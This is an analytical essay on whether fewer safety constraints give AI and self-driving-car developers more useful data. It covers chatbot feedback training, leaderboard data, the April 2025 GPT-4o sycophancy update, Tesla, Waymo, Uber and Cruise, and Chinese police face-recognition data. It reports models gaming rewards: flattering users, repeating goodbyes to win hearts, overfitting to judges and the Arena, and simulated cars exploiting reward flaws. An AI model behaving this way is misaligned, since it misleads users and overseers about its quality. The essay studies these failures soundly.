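Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict which replies would get hearts, then trained the chatbot to write replies that this model scored highly. They also rewarded the chatbot for helpfulness and safety, as scored by separate models trained on experts' ratings. They compared three weights for the predicted-heart score in this training, using a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

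| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, for example when a user kept typing gibberish. Its tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues say in their summary of the results that the training maintained helpfulness and safety. That overstates the result for the version that won 28% more hearts, because its scores for both fell.

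This gain was in approval, not capability. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling true statements from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering unsafe examples out of its training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Han and colleagues did not test whether training for hearts makes users stay longer, but if it does, a chatbot could gain users and data while becoming less helpful.

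A large user base is also a big advantage in collecting hearts, because users give one to about 0.1% of replies. The 100,000 hearts in the training set therefore represent roughly 100 million replies, and a chatbot with few users would take a long time to collect that many hearts.

### Whether conversations make a model more capable

Written replies contain more information than heart reactions, and criticism is much more common than praise. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users tried again with a correction or clarification in about 27% of their messages and expressed satisfaction in only 1.25%.

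Jin and colleagues had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, use the user's next message to rewrite unsatisfactory answers, then trained it to prefer the rewritten versions. For comparison, they ran the same process without showing the model the user's complaint or its first answer. The first two columns of the table show win rates, and the third shows a test score. For the first column, an AI judge compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's and tried to pick the one the user would prefer.

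| Training | Judged as the user would | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers written without the complaint | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Answers rewritten using the complaint | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

On the two general tests of following instructions, the model gained almost as much from training on users' questions alone as it did with their complaints included, which added only about one point. The complaints may also have helped to identify which questions were worth training on. They helped more, by nearly six points, when the judge considered what the particular user wanted.

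Jin and colleagues also report that average scores on four science and mathematics reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. This is a real improvement in general capability, but the feedback came from simulated users. These simulated users pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong, using errors that human annotators had already found. Few ordinary users could identify such errors reliably.

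#### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to train on conversations without a separate judge. It is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the answer it would have given had it known what the user would say next. Each token of the original answer gets the score

log(probability of the token given the user's next message / probability without it)

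If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the model gives the extra words a lower probability once it takes the complaint into account. A word whose probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1 scores −1.4 (the natural log of 0.1/0.4), and training makes the model less likely to use it in similar situations. If the user's next message is about something else, the scores stay close to zero and the model barely changes.

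After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, the open model Qwen3-8B improved slightly on every main test. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning rose from 62.5% to 63.3%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained eight points on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at difficult mathematics and coding prompts, so it mainly learned to give answers that the AlpacaEval judge preferred.

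The method adapted to individuals much faster. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. This is the within-user learning that Hagiu and Wright describe. It apparently takes so few exchanges that a late entrant could quickly learn a new customer's tastes.

#### Practising for the leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers value a high rank on its leaderboard, and those that serve their own models on the site can collect all the prompts sent to them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) measured how much this data improves performance on the Arena by training three copies of a model from the AI company Cohere, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples drawn from the Arena. The copies had win rates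 of 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively, against a rival model on a test made of Arena prompts.

These large gains did not extend to general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The Arena data taught the model to do well on Arena prompts, some of which recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer with privileged access to users could use that access to climb the leaderboard and attract customers without building a more capable model.

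### When a model keeps learning and when it decays

All these experiments trained a model once or over a limited period, but mistakes could accumulate in a permanent loop. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulations of up to a year. In each, a very small model attempted tasks by day and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Most simulations were set in an online shop, where the model had to find and buy what a customer asked for.

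When the judge had access to the true outcome, the shopping model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed near that level. When the shopping model judged itself with the help of the customer's comments, its score peaked at 52 around the sixth day and ended the year at 5. Kongsilp then used a separate model to assess the customers' reactions. One version misclassified polite farewells, such as "thanks for trying", as signs of success. In three of five runs, it accepted failed attempts like these as training examples on the first night, and the shopping model almost entirely stopped buying things.

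A stricter reader, which ignored any reaction that wasn't a clear verdict, kept four of five runs close to the best result for two weeks. By day 60 those four had also declined, to scores between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp does not know why they declined.

User reactions were an even worse training signal when customers couldn't check the agent's work. In simulated customer service, customers thanked the agent but couldn't see whether it had changed the right booking in the company's database. The agent had failed in about 80% of the conversations used for training, and after training, the larger of the two models completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Training it only on true successes still lowered its overall score, to 13%. It improved on airline tasks but got worse at the others.

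General capability did not rise in any of these experiments. Even the successful shopping models learned mainly to complete a purchase, and the products they bought matched the requests no better than before. The models were tiny and the users were simulated, so larger systems may well be more robust. But no model can learn from a user's reaction to an error that the user didn't notice. Programmers can notice errors more easily than most people, because broken code often fails when they run it.

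### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the same weakness in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update made its model more sycophantic. The company trains its models on a mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably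 made the problem worse, but OpenAI does not say they were the only cause.

Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results, and it released the update.

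By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong with the model, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

User complaints would not have exposed this kind of trick in a short test, because the users in the test were pleased. Real users' reactions helped cause the problem and then helped justify the release. But within three days, wide deployment revealed the problem, which OpenAI's own tests had missed. A more cautious developer would have avoided the embarrassment but might not have discovered the gap in its tests so soon. It could still learn from the episode, because OpenAI published its explanation.

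The episode probably did little direct harm to OpenAI's data collection. ChatGPT stayed online throughout, and the company lost a few days of progress on one update. The episode is evidence that permissive use of feedback can make a product worse, but it is weaker evidence that the market punishes such use severely.

### Better data or merely more

The Arena experiment gives a rough estimate of how steeply performance improves with more Arena data. Each model trained on about 166,000 examples, so the 30% and 70% mixtures contained roughly 50,000 and 116,000 from the Arena. The first 50,000 reduced the model's losses to its rival by a quarter. Increasing the number to 116,000, about 1.2 doublings, reduced them by another 13%, or about 10% per doubling. This is half the classic figure for aircraft factories, but it comes from only two mixtures, in which Arena data also displaced other training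 material. General knowledge scores stayed flat or fell slightly.

If each doubling of data cuts the error rate by 10%, a constraint that halved a developer's data would raise its error rate on familiar kinds of prompt by about 11%, and one that removed 5% of the data would raise it by less than 1%. Large developers can collect tens of thousands of useful corrections quickly, even under strict rules. Constraints do the most harm to developers too small to get past the early stage, where extra data reduces error most, and to those that rely on signals as rare as Meta's heart reactions.

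None of the experiments removed a safeguard from a live product and measured the resulting data. Indirect evidence suggests that doing so would not usually produce better data. A chatbot that never refused would probably collect more heart reactions, but mostly from people whose requests it should have refused. Training on those reactions would then make it even less likely to refuse. The exception is data on the subject the safeguard blocked. For example, if a model helped security researchers write attacks, their corrections could make it better at doing so.

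Careful filtering improved the results, although it reduces the quantity of data. With filtering, Jin and colleagues' rewriting method gained 23.4 points when judged as users would and 17.7 on general tests. Without it, the gains were 2.5 and 3.3. Kleine Buening and colleagues drew their main dataset from a selected subset of about 3% of WildChat. When they trained on the same number of randomly chosen conversations, the gains shrank, and performance on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly below its level before training. They also warn that users could teach a model to mislead people or break its developer's rules, and that their method can't distinguish such lessons from harmless ones.

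Limiting who may use a product can do more damage than the loss of data volume alone, because it can also make the data less varied. Jin and colleagues got better results with data from 1,268 users who had a few conversations each than with the same amount of data from ten users. A developer that released a model only to a handful of similar organisations would lose this variety, but it could keep much of it by admitting a small but varied group.

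Privacy rules may keep some of the best data out of training. The companies most likely to switch on Cursor's Privacy Mode are presumably those with valuable code that exists nowhere else, which Dong and colleagues think matters most. A developer with looser terms could therefore get better examples as well as more of them. But a large developer can also get such code from its own programmers. Tencent collected its corrections from programmers at Tencent Cloud, and another developer could collect them from its own staff before releasing its assistant to the public.

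## Self-driving cars: Tesla, Waymo and Cruise

Collisions give developers of self-driving cars very clear feedback, because a crash is a failure whatever the passenger thought of the ride. The developers disagree about how to gather the other data they need. Tesla put an unfinished system in its customers' cars and relies on the customers to catch its mistakes. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a much smaller fleet and sends its cars out without a driver only after they pass its own safety review. Both companies want a driverless taxi, so they are the closest real example of a permissive developer competing with a constrained one.

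### Two ways to gather driving data

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route, but the customer has to watch the road and remains legally responsible. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within a defined area and can stop safely without human help.

When a customer takes over from FSD, the car can send Tesla a short recording. Tesla uses these recordings, along with examples of good human driving, to train a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking. It then sends the new version to customers' cars over the internet. Customers pay for the cars, the electricity and the software, so Tesla makes money from collecting its data. By Tesla's count, customers had driven more than 7 billion miles with FSD by the end of 2025.

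Waymo describes its data flywheel in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. A program called the Critic looks for bad driving in millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles. Other software labels the relevant recordings, and engineers retrain the models. Each new version must pass simulation tests and then a safety assessment before it reaches the road.

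Waymo could have released a driver-assistance system to customers, as Tesla did. In 2013 Google let employees try one on motorways, and found them napping, putting on make-up and playing with their phones while the car drove. It dropped the product and concentrated on cars that need no driver. This safety constraint on who could use the system meant that Waymo gave up all the customer data that Tesla now collects.

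### Which company has more data

The answer depends on which miles are counted. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) compares the miles that Tesla and Waymo report driving with no human supervisor in the car. The table adds Tesla's supervised miles and its driverless total. The driverless total comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla.

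| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles per week | 3.90 million (average, April to June 2026) | 558,000 (best week by late October 2026) |
| Total driverless miles | 271 million (by June 2026) | nearly 2 million (by September 2026) |
| Miles supervised by customers | none | over 7 billion (by the end of 2025) |

Waymo, the more constrained developer, is far ahead of Tesla in driverless miles, partly because its caution has given it access to more places. Unlike Tesla, Waymo can offer paid driverless rides in California, and its fleets in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area each drive more miles a week than Tesla's entire driverless network. Tesla's robotaxis operate mostly in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

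Tesla's driverless mileage is growing very fast, however. The company removed the human safety monitors from its first robotaxis in January 2026. In July it claimed 380,000 driverless miles, and it reached a million in early September, as Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. In the week ending 18 October, it drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin, 30% more than the week before. Waymo had averaged 406,000 a week there in the spring. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the race "was never a real contest", though he was comparing Tesla's best week with a four-month-old Waymo figure.

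On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles without saying whether they included supervised ones. If they were all driverless, Tesla must have averaged about 900,000 miles a week since the end of September, well above its highest weekly total up to late October. That is possible at its recent rate of growth. If its weekly mileage doubled every month from October's level, it would pass 4 million miles, roughly Waymo's weekly rate in June, after about three months.

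Tesla would take longer to overcome Waymo's head start in total miles, but a learning curve depends on the ratio of their mileage, which is shrinking quickly. Waymo had well over 100 times Tesla's driverless mileage this summer, and by December the ratio may have fallen below 40.

### How much more data improves driving

Researchers test driving models in two ways. In an open-loop test, they compare the path a model proposes with the path a human driver took in a recording. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so its mistakes affect the situations it faces next.

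In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models to predict the next eleven seconds of traffic from the previous five. The data came from 447,000 hours of driving, or 5.6 million miles. The researchers describe the error with the same kind of curve used for language models, with a floor and an extra term for model size.

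Error fell steadily as the researchers increased computing power, then began to flatten. They could not tell whether the flattening came from the unpredictability of traffic or from limits of the study, such as overlapping training examples. A tenfold increase in computing power was best used for a model about four times as large, trained on nearly three times as many examples. The best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, so driving models seem to need a lot of data for their size.

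Closed-loop performance improved too. Baniodeh and colleagues ran 30-second simulations and counted a failure when the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than a human driver had. Failures became rarer as training grew, but the models and the data grew together, so this result doesn't isolate the value of data.

Waymo's safety drivers drove all 5.6 million miles by hand. About 220 people driving full time could cover the 447,000 hours in a year, so a developer with enough money can collect such a dataset before it releases anything. Tesla's customers had driven more than a thousand times as many miles with FSD by the end of 2025.

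#### Where the gains slow down

In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of data more directly. Working partly at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, they trained models to imitate human driving, using between 10,000 and 4 million short examples. In open-loop tests, error fell 12% with each doubling of the number of examples (a power law with exponent −0.188).

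The closed-loop results were less encouraging. Scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising, but gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. That is roughly 1,500 to 5,300 hours of driving, which 300 taxis driving 18 hours each would collect in a day. If that result held for commercial systems, a constraint that halved a large fleet's mileage would hardly affect its safety. But the closed-loop test used only 100 scenarios, and Zheng and colleagues studied only one kind of model.

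With other methods, the gains from more data level off at different points. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained to imitate drivers approached a plateau after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), a planner that predicts a single path improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes, while one that generates many possible paths was still improving at the largest dataset. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites a study by Naumann and colleagues that found roughly logarithmic gains in both open- and closed-loop tests. Much of the apparent saturation may therefore come from small or badly suited models.

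Jeon and colleagues also looked inside their models to see which other vehicles they were tracking. More data made the models better at ignoring irrelevant cars but not at recognising a dangerous one in time. When the researchers corrected a model's internal prediction of where the other car was going, the model's plan usually became safer. Most recordings show people driving straight ahead with nothing happening, and adding more of these does little to help models recognise dangerous cars sooner.

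Examples of rare situations help much more. Zheng and colleagues picked two types of lane change and merge that their model handled badly, and added examples of each without increasing the total amount of data. Going from 4,972 to 21,836 examples of one type cut the error by 33%, and going from 643 to 2,569 of the other cut it by 23%. Each doubling therefore cut the error by an average of 17% for the first type and 13% for the second. That is at least as much as doubling the whole dataset, which takes far more examples.

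#### Learning without a fleet

A developer can also learn from cars it doesn't drive. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on Waymo cars' recordings of other road users, and found that ten miles of this observed driving were as useful as two to three miles of demonstration by a Waymo driver. Footage from sources other than Waymo's cars might be less useful.

Simulation may replace even more real-world driving data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars by having them drive among copies of themselves, with only 30 minutes of human driving to teach them human conventions. Comparable imitation methods use 2,500 times as much human data. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The result isn't yet a robotaxi. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), which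 used no human data, found that its simulated cars ignored stop signs, exploited flaws in the reward at traffic lights and relied too much on other cars to get out of the way.

### Crash records

Waymo has the best evidence that its cars are safe. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind people normally report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The comparison covered about 50 million Waymo miles and excluded minor bumps, which robotaxi companies must report but human drivers often don't.

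The study's human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted, so a careful driver would compare better with Waymo. Waymo's crash rate was slightly above the human rate in Austin, where it was still testing and had driven few miles. A larger share of its crashes also happened in the dark, even though lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, doesn't need daylight.

Waymo's own analysis covers more miles and more serious crashes. Waymo (2026) compares 220 million driverless miles, up to March 2026, with human driving in the same areas. It gives percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, from which the approximate totals follow:

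| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 50 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 370 | 67 |
| Any injury | 860 | 155 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, though Waymo chose the human benchmark. Waymo's cars still make dangerous mistakes. TechSpot reports that Waymo recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis because some had driven into construction zones on freeways.

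#### What Tesla's crash reports can show

Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated system is driving or shortly after someone switches it off. The rules cover more of the minor crashes for driverless cars than for driver-assistance systems. Companies don't have to publish their mileage, which makes crash rates hard to calculate, and they can ask the regulator to withhold crash details. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions limit what the public can learn even about deaths.

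Motorhead counts 24 driverless Tesla crashes up to September over nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 per million. This isn't comparable to the insurers' figure of 1.28, because the raw reports include minor crashes. A comparison with Waymo's raw reports is fairer, though still very rough. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, have together filed more than 2,700 reports since 2021. Waymo alone had probably driven over 300 million driverless miles by September, so its raw rate is at most about 9 per million. Tesla's record looks worse than Waymo's, but perhaps not by much.

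Tesla's driverless crash rate appears to have fallen from about 20 per million miles through July to about 10 in August and September, though there were too few crashes to establish a trend. Motorhead presents the record as a deterioration, with three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September, but Tesla's mileage grew even faster. By the company's own figures, it had driven about 450,000 driverless miles by the end of July and drove another 1.5 million in the next two months.

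The numbers are also too small to support Tesla's safety claims. In July the company reported 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At the insurers' crash rate for human drivers, a person would have had only one or two police-reportable crashes over that distance, and might easily have had none.

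Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and that both crashes with reported injuries happened in tests at higher speeds with a driver on board. More worrying, Motorhead found five robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator had steered the car into something, usually after it had got stuck. None of Waymo's or Zoox's reports described a remote operator driving at the time of a crash.

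The supervised system does far more harm in total because far more people use it. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 reported crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. Motorhead finds that FSD crashes have recently grown faster than FSD miles, partly because customers use it more in cities. These totals don't show whether the same people would have crashed less without FSD. Other road users, who never agreed to take part in Tesla's data collection, also bear its risks.

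### Whether supervised miles are a "false summit"

Waymo argues that Tesla is taking the wrong approach by trying to turn a driver-assistance system into a driverless one. It calls this "a false summit" because a human supervisor takes over in the situations the car needs to learn to handle. When a customer grabs the wheel, Tesla learns that the customer was worried, but not what the car would have done next.

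The argument is strongest for testing. In Waymo's areas, human drivers would have had about one serious-injury crash every 4.4 million miles. By a standard rule of thumb, a company must drive three times that distance, about 13 million miles, without such a crash to be 95% confident that it beats human drivers. To show in the same way that it matched Waymo's rate, it would need about 220 million miles. Supervised miles can't provide this evidence, because the supervisor prevents some of the crashes.

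Waymo's advantage is weaker for training. Its own scaling study used only human driving, and Tesla has enormous amounts of that. Fleet size matters most for rare events. If an event happens once in 10 million miles, Waymo's driverless fleet would encounter it every two or three weeks, while Tesla's customers would have encountered it about 700 times in 7 billion miles. Tesla still has to find those moments among billions of ordinary ones, and its cars have to record them well enough to learn from.

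Waymo's history suggests that safe driving without supervision doesn't require the roughly 10 billion miles of training data that Musk said in January 2026 it would take. Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, and it opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix that October. Tesla began removing its safety monitors more than five years later, after its customers had driven about 350 times Waymo's early-2020 total, so a shortage of miles didn't hold Tesla back.

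Tesla's better argument is cost. Its cars rely on cameras, which are much cheaper than Waymo's mix of cameras, lidar and radar, and they don't depend on detailed maps of each city. If the system works in one place, Tesla can build many cars and send them almost anywhere. Its supporters say it will overtake Waymo as soon as its software generalises. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* found no clear evidence of this in August, when Tesla had reported only 380,000 driverless miles. That judgement looks dated because Tesla has grown since then. According to Kothari, its robotaxi fleet has gone from about a dozen cars in June 2025 to more than 1,300.

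Waymo isn't neutral either. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would also protect its head start.

### Sensors, maps and money

Comparing Waymo with Tesla can't show how much data helps, because the companies differ in many other ways. Waymo says its models perceived their surroundings far better with three kinds of sensor than with fewer. It also runs a separate safety system that checks every manoeuvre before the car makes it, whereas Tesla relies on a single network from camera to steering wheel. Tesla may have needed more data because its cars' sensors capture less information. Nobody has isolated the effect of data by training Waymo's system on Tesla's data or putting Waymo's sensors on Tesla's fleet.

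Waymo began working on self-driving cars in 2009, years before Tesla, and Alphabet has funded it throughout. It pays for every mile its cars drive, so it depends on investors who will tolerate years of losses. Tesla can survive being wrong for a long time because it earns money from cars and software in the meantime. This income is an advantage of the permissive route, but it would help Tesla even if the data were worthless.

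Uber and Cruise are better comparisons for Waymo because, like Waymo, they used lidar and detailed maps, had wealthy backers and tested on some of the same streets. The companies differed more in how much risk they were willing to take.

### What haste cost Uber

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco, with operators at the wheel but without the permit that California required. The state revoked the cars' registrations within days, and Uber took them to Arizona, which had hardly any rules. By the end of 2017 it had driven about 2 million miles, roughly half as many as Waymo, but its cars still weren't nearly as good. The New York Times reported in March 2018 that Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles between interventions by its operators, while Waymo's cars in California averaged about 5,600. The companies may have counted interventions differently,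 but that would hardly explain a gap of 400 to one.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator had been watching a video on a phone. Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber hadn't designed the software to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

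Uber stopped testing everywhere. Arizona suspended its permission on 26 March, and Uber let its California permit expire at the end of the month. It returned to public roads nine months later with a handful of cars in Pittsburgh, and California gave it a new permit only in February 2020. That December Uber agreed to hand its whole self-driving division to a rival, Aurora, and to invest $400 million in Aurora.

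### What haste cost Cruise

Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, came much closer to success. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Cruise expanded fast and had driven about 5 million driverless miles by the autumn, compared with Waymo's 7 million. A week after the state's decision, one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine, and the state told the company to halve its fleet while officials investigated.

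On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars and had not at first disclosed the dragging. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

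Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and in December the company dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. By then it had a few cars back on the road with human supervisors. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

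The fines were trivial compared with that sum. Cruise's larger losses were more than a year of driverless operation and the trust of the regulators who could have let it resume. In the earlier example of firms that risk a halt, a temporary ban barely reduced a permissive firm's lead because the firm then resumed as before. Uber and Cruise also had a legal way to return, but their owners gave up before they could rebuild.

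Haste was only part of the cause in both cases. A human driver started the Cruise accident, and the company's lack of candour probably hurt it more than the dragging did. Cruise was also losing billions of dollars a year, and General Motors said competition and the cost of expanding had influenced its decision. General Motors might eventually have given up on Cruise even without the accident. Even so, Cruise went from almost three-quarters of Waymo's driverless mileage to none within a month, and the data it had collected didn't prevent that.

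Tesla has not had to halt its program, although people have died in crashes involving its systems. Because its customers remain legally responsible, a fatal crash usually leads to an investigation or a lawsuit instead. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered the company to pay $243 million over a death involving Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, and Tesla went on collecting data as before. Having fewer safety constraints may therefore be less risky for the developer than for the public, as long as a human sits behind the wheel.

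Tesla's driverless cars no longer have that protection. NHTSA is examining how Tesla decided that a car without pedals meets federal safety standards. It opened that review, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), on the day the Cybercab entered service. In October it opened *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) to consider a petition over alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis near schools. NHTSA has not taken any cars off the road as a result of either review.

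### Whether one company's crash slowed the others

Uber's accident briefly affected the whole industry. Toyota paused its tests on American roads, and the start-up nuTonomy did the same in Boston. In a survey by the American Automobile Association, the share of drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018. A federal bill that would have allowed many more self-driving cars failed in the Senate in 2018, though it had already faced opposition over safety.

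Waymo kept going and launched a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018. After Cruise's accident, California suspended only Cruise. In March 2024, California let Waymo expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula, over the objections of local officials. Waymo's driverless mileage has since grown from about 7 million miles to more than 271 million, and by August 2026 it was providing over 500,000 paid rides a week. Waymo might have grown even faster if Cruise's accident hadn't frightened people, but it also gained from losing its closest competitor, much as the safe firm does in Choi and colleagues' model.

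Regulators could distinguish between the companies partly because Waymo had published enough data to show that its cars were safer. Regulators may find it harder to do so again if the next serious accident involves Waymo, because it still drives most of the country's driverless miles and the other companies have much less safety evidence of their own.

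## States with looser and stricter rules: China, the European Union and Ukraine

When California enforced its permit rule, Uber moved its self-driving cars to Arizona. National rules are harder to escape, because a developer that leaves a country leaves behind most of the people whose data it wanted. A permissive country might therefore give its own developers an advantage that foreign developers can't gain by moving there.

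Police surveillance is a good place to look for an advantage from looser rules. China's police film the streets with dense networks of cameras and let private companies work with the footage. The EU bans scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and allows police to use live face recognition in public only in narrow cases.

China does restrict some uses of data and AI. It has had a general privacy law since 2021, and since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security review before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. A Chinese developer may therefore face fewer constraints than developers elsewhere in face recognition, but more in chatbots.

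### What police data did for Chinese companies

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies Chinese face-recognition companies that won police contracts. These contracts can give a company access to street video and sometimes to images labelled with people's names. A 2018 contract with a city police force in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The founder of a leading Chinese AI company said in 2019 that government data were "the biggest source of data for AI firms like us".

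Beraja and colleagues compared companies that had all won police contracts, but in places with different numbers of cameras per person. Comparing them with companies that had no police contracts would prove little, because a contract also brings money, prestige and political connections. For each prefecture (a region usually centred on a city), they divided the number of high-resolution cameras that local government had bought by the population. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture was above the median at the time, and data-scarce if it was below. They used cameras per person because an algorithm learns more from several images of the same face.

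They matched government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 face-recognition companies, then counted the software each company registered with the authorities. They used a neural network to sort the software by intended customer. Of the 919 companies whose first government contract came from the police, 387 had a data-rich first contract and 532 had a data-scarce one.

The estimate they wanted is

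effect of more data = change in output after a data-rich contract − change in output after a data-scarce contract

The calculation compares each company with its own past and removes growth common to the whole industry. The table shows the estimated number of extra products three years after the first contract. The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

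| Software for | After a data-scarce contract | After a data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial customers | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 (0.8 to 2.9) |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 (1.7 to 4.2) |

Beraja and colleagues put the gain in commercial products at 20.2% of what companies had produced before the contract, and the gain in government products at 51.9%. The second figure seems to use a different baseline, because the companies had produced an average of 7.8 government products beforehand, which would make the gain about 37%.

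The commercial gain was also slow and uneven. It reached one product after a year, fell to half a product six months later and rose above one again only in the third year.

#### Why the data served both police and shops

Beraja and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of production:

- commercial software depends on government data, private data, shared tools, and the staff and equipment assigned to commercial work
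- government software depends on the same government data, private data and shared tools, and on the staff and equipment assigned to government work

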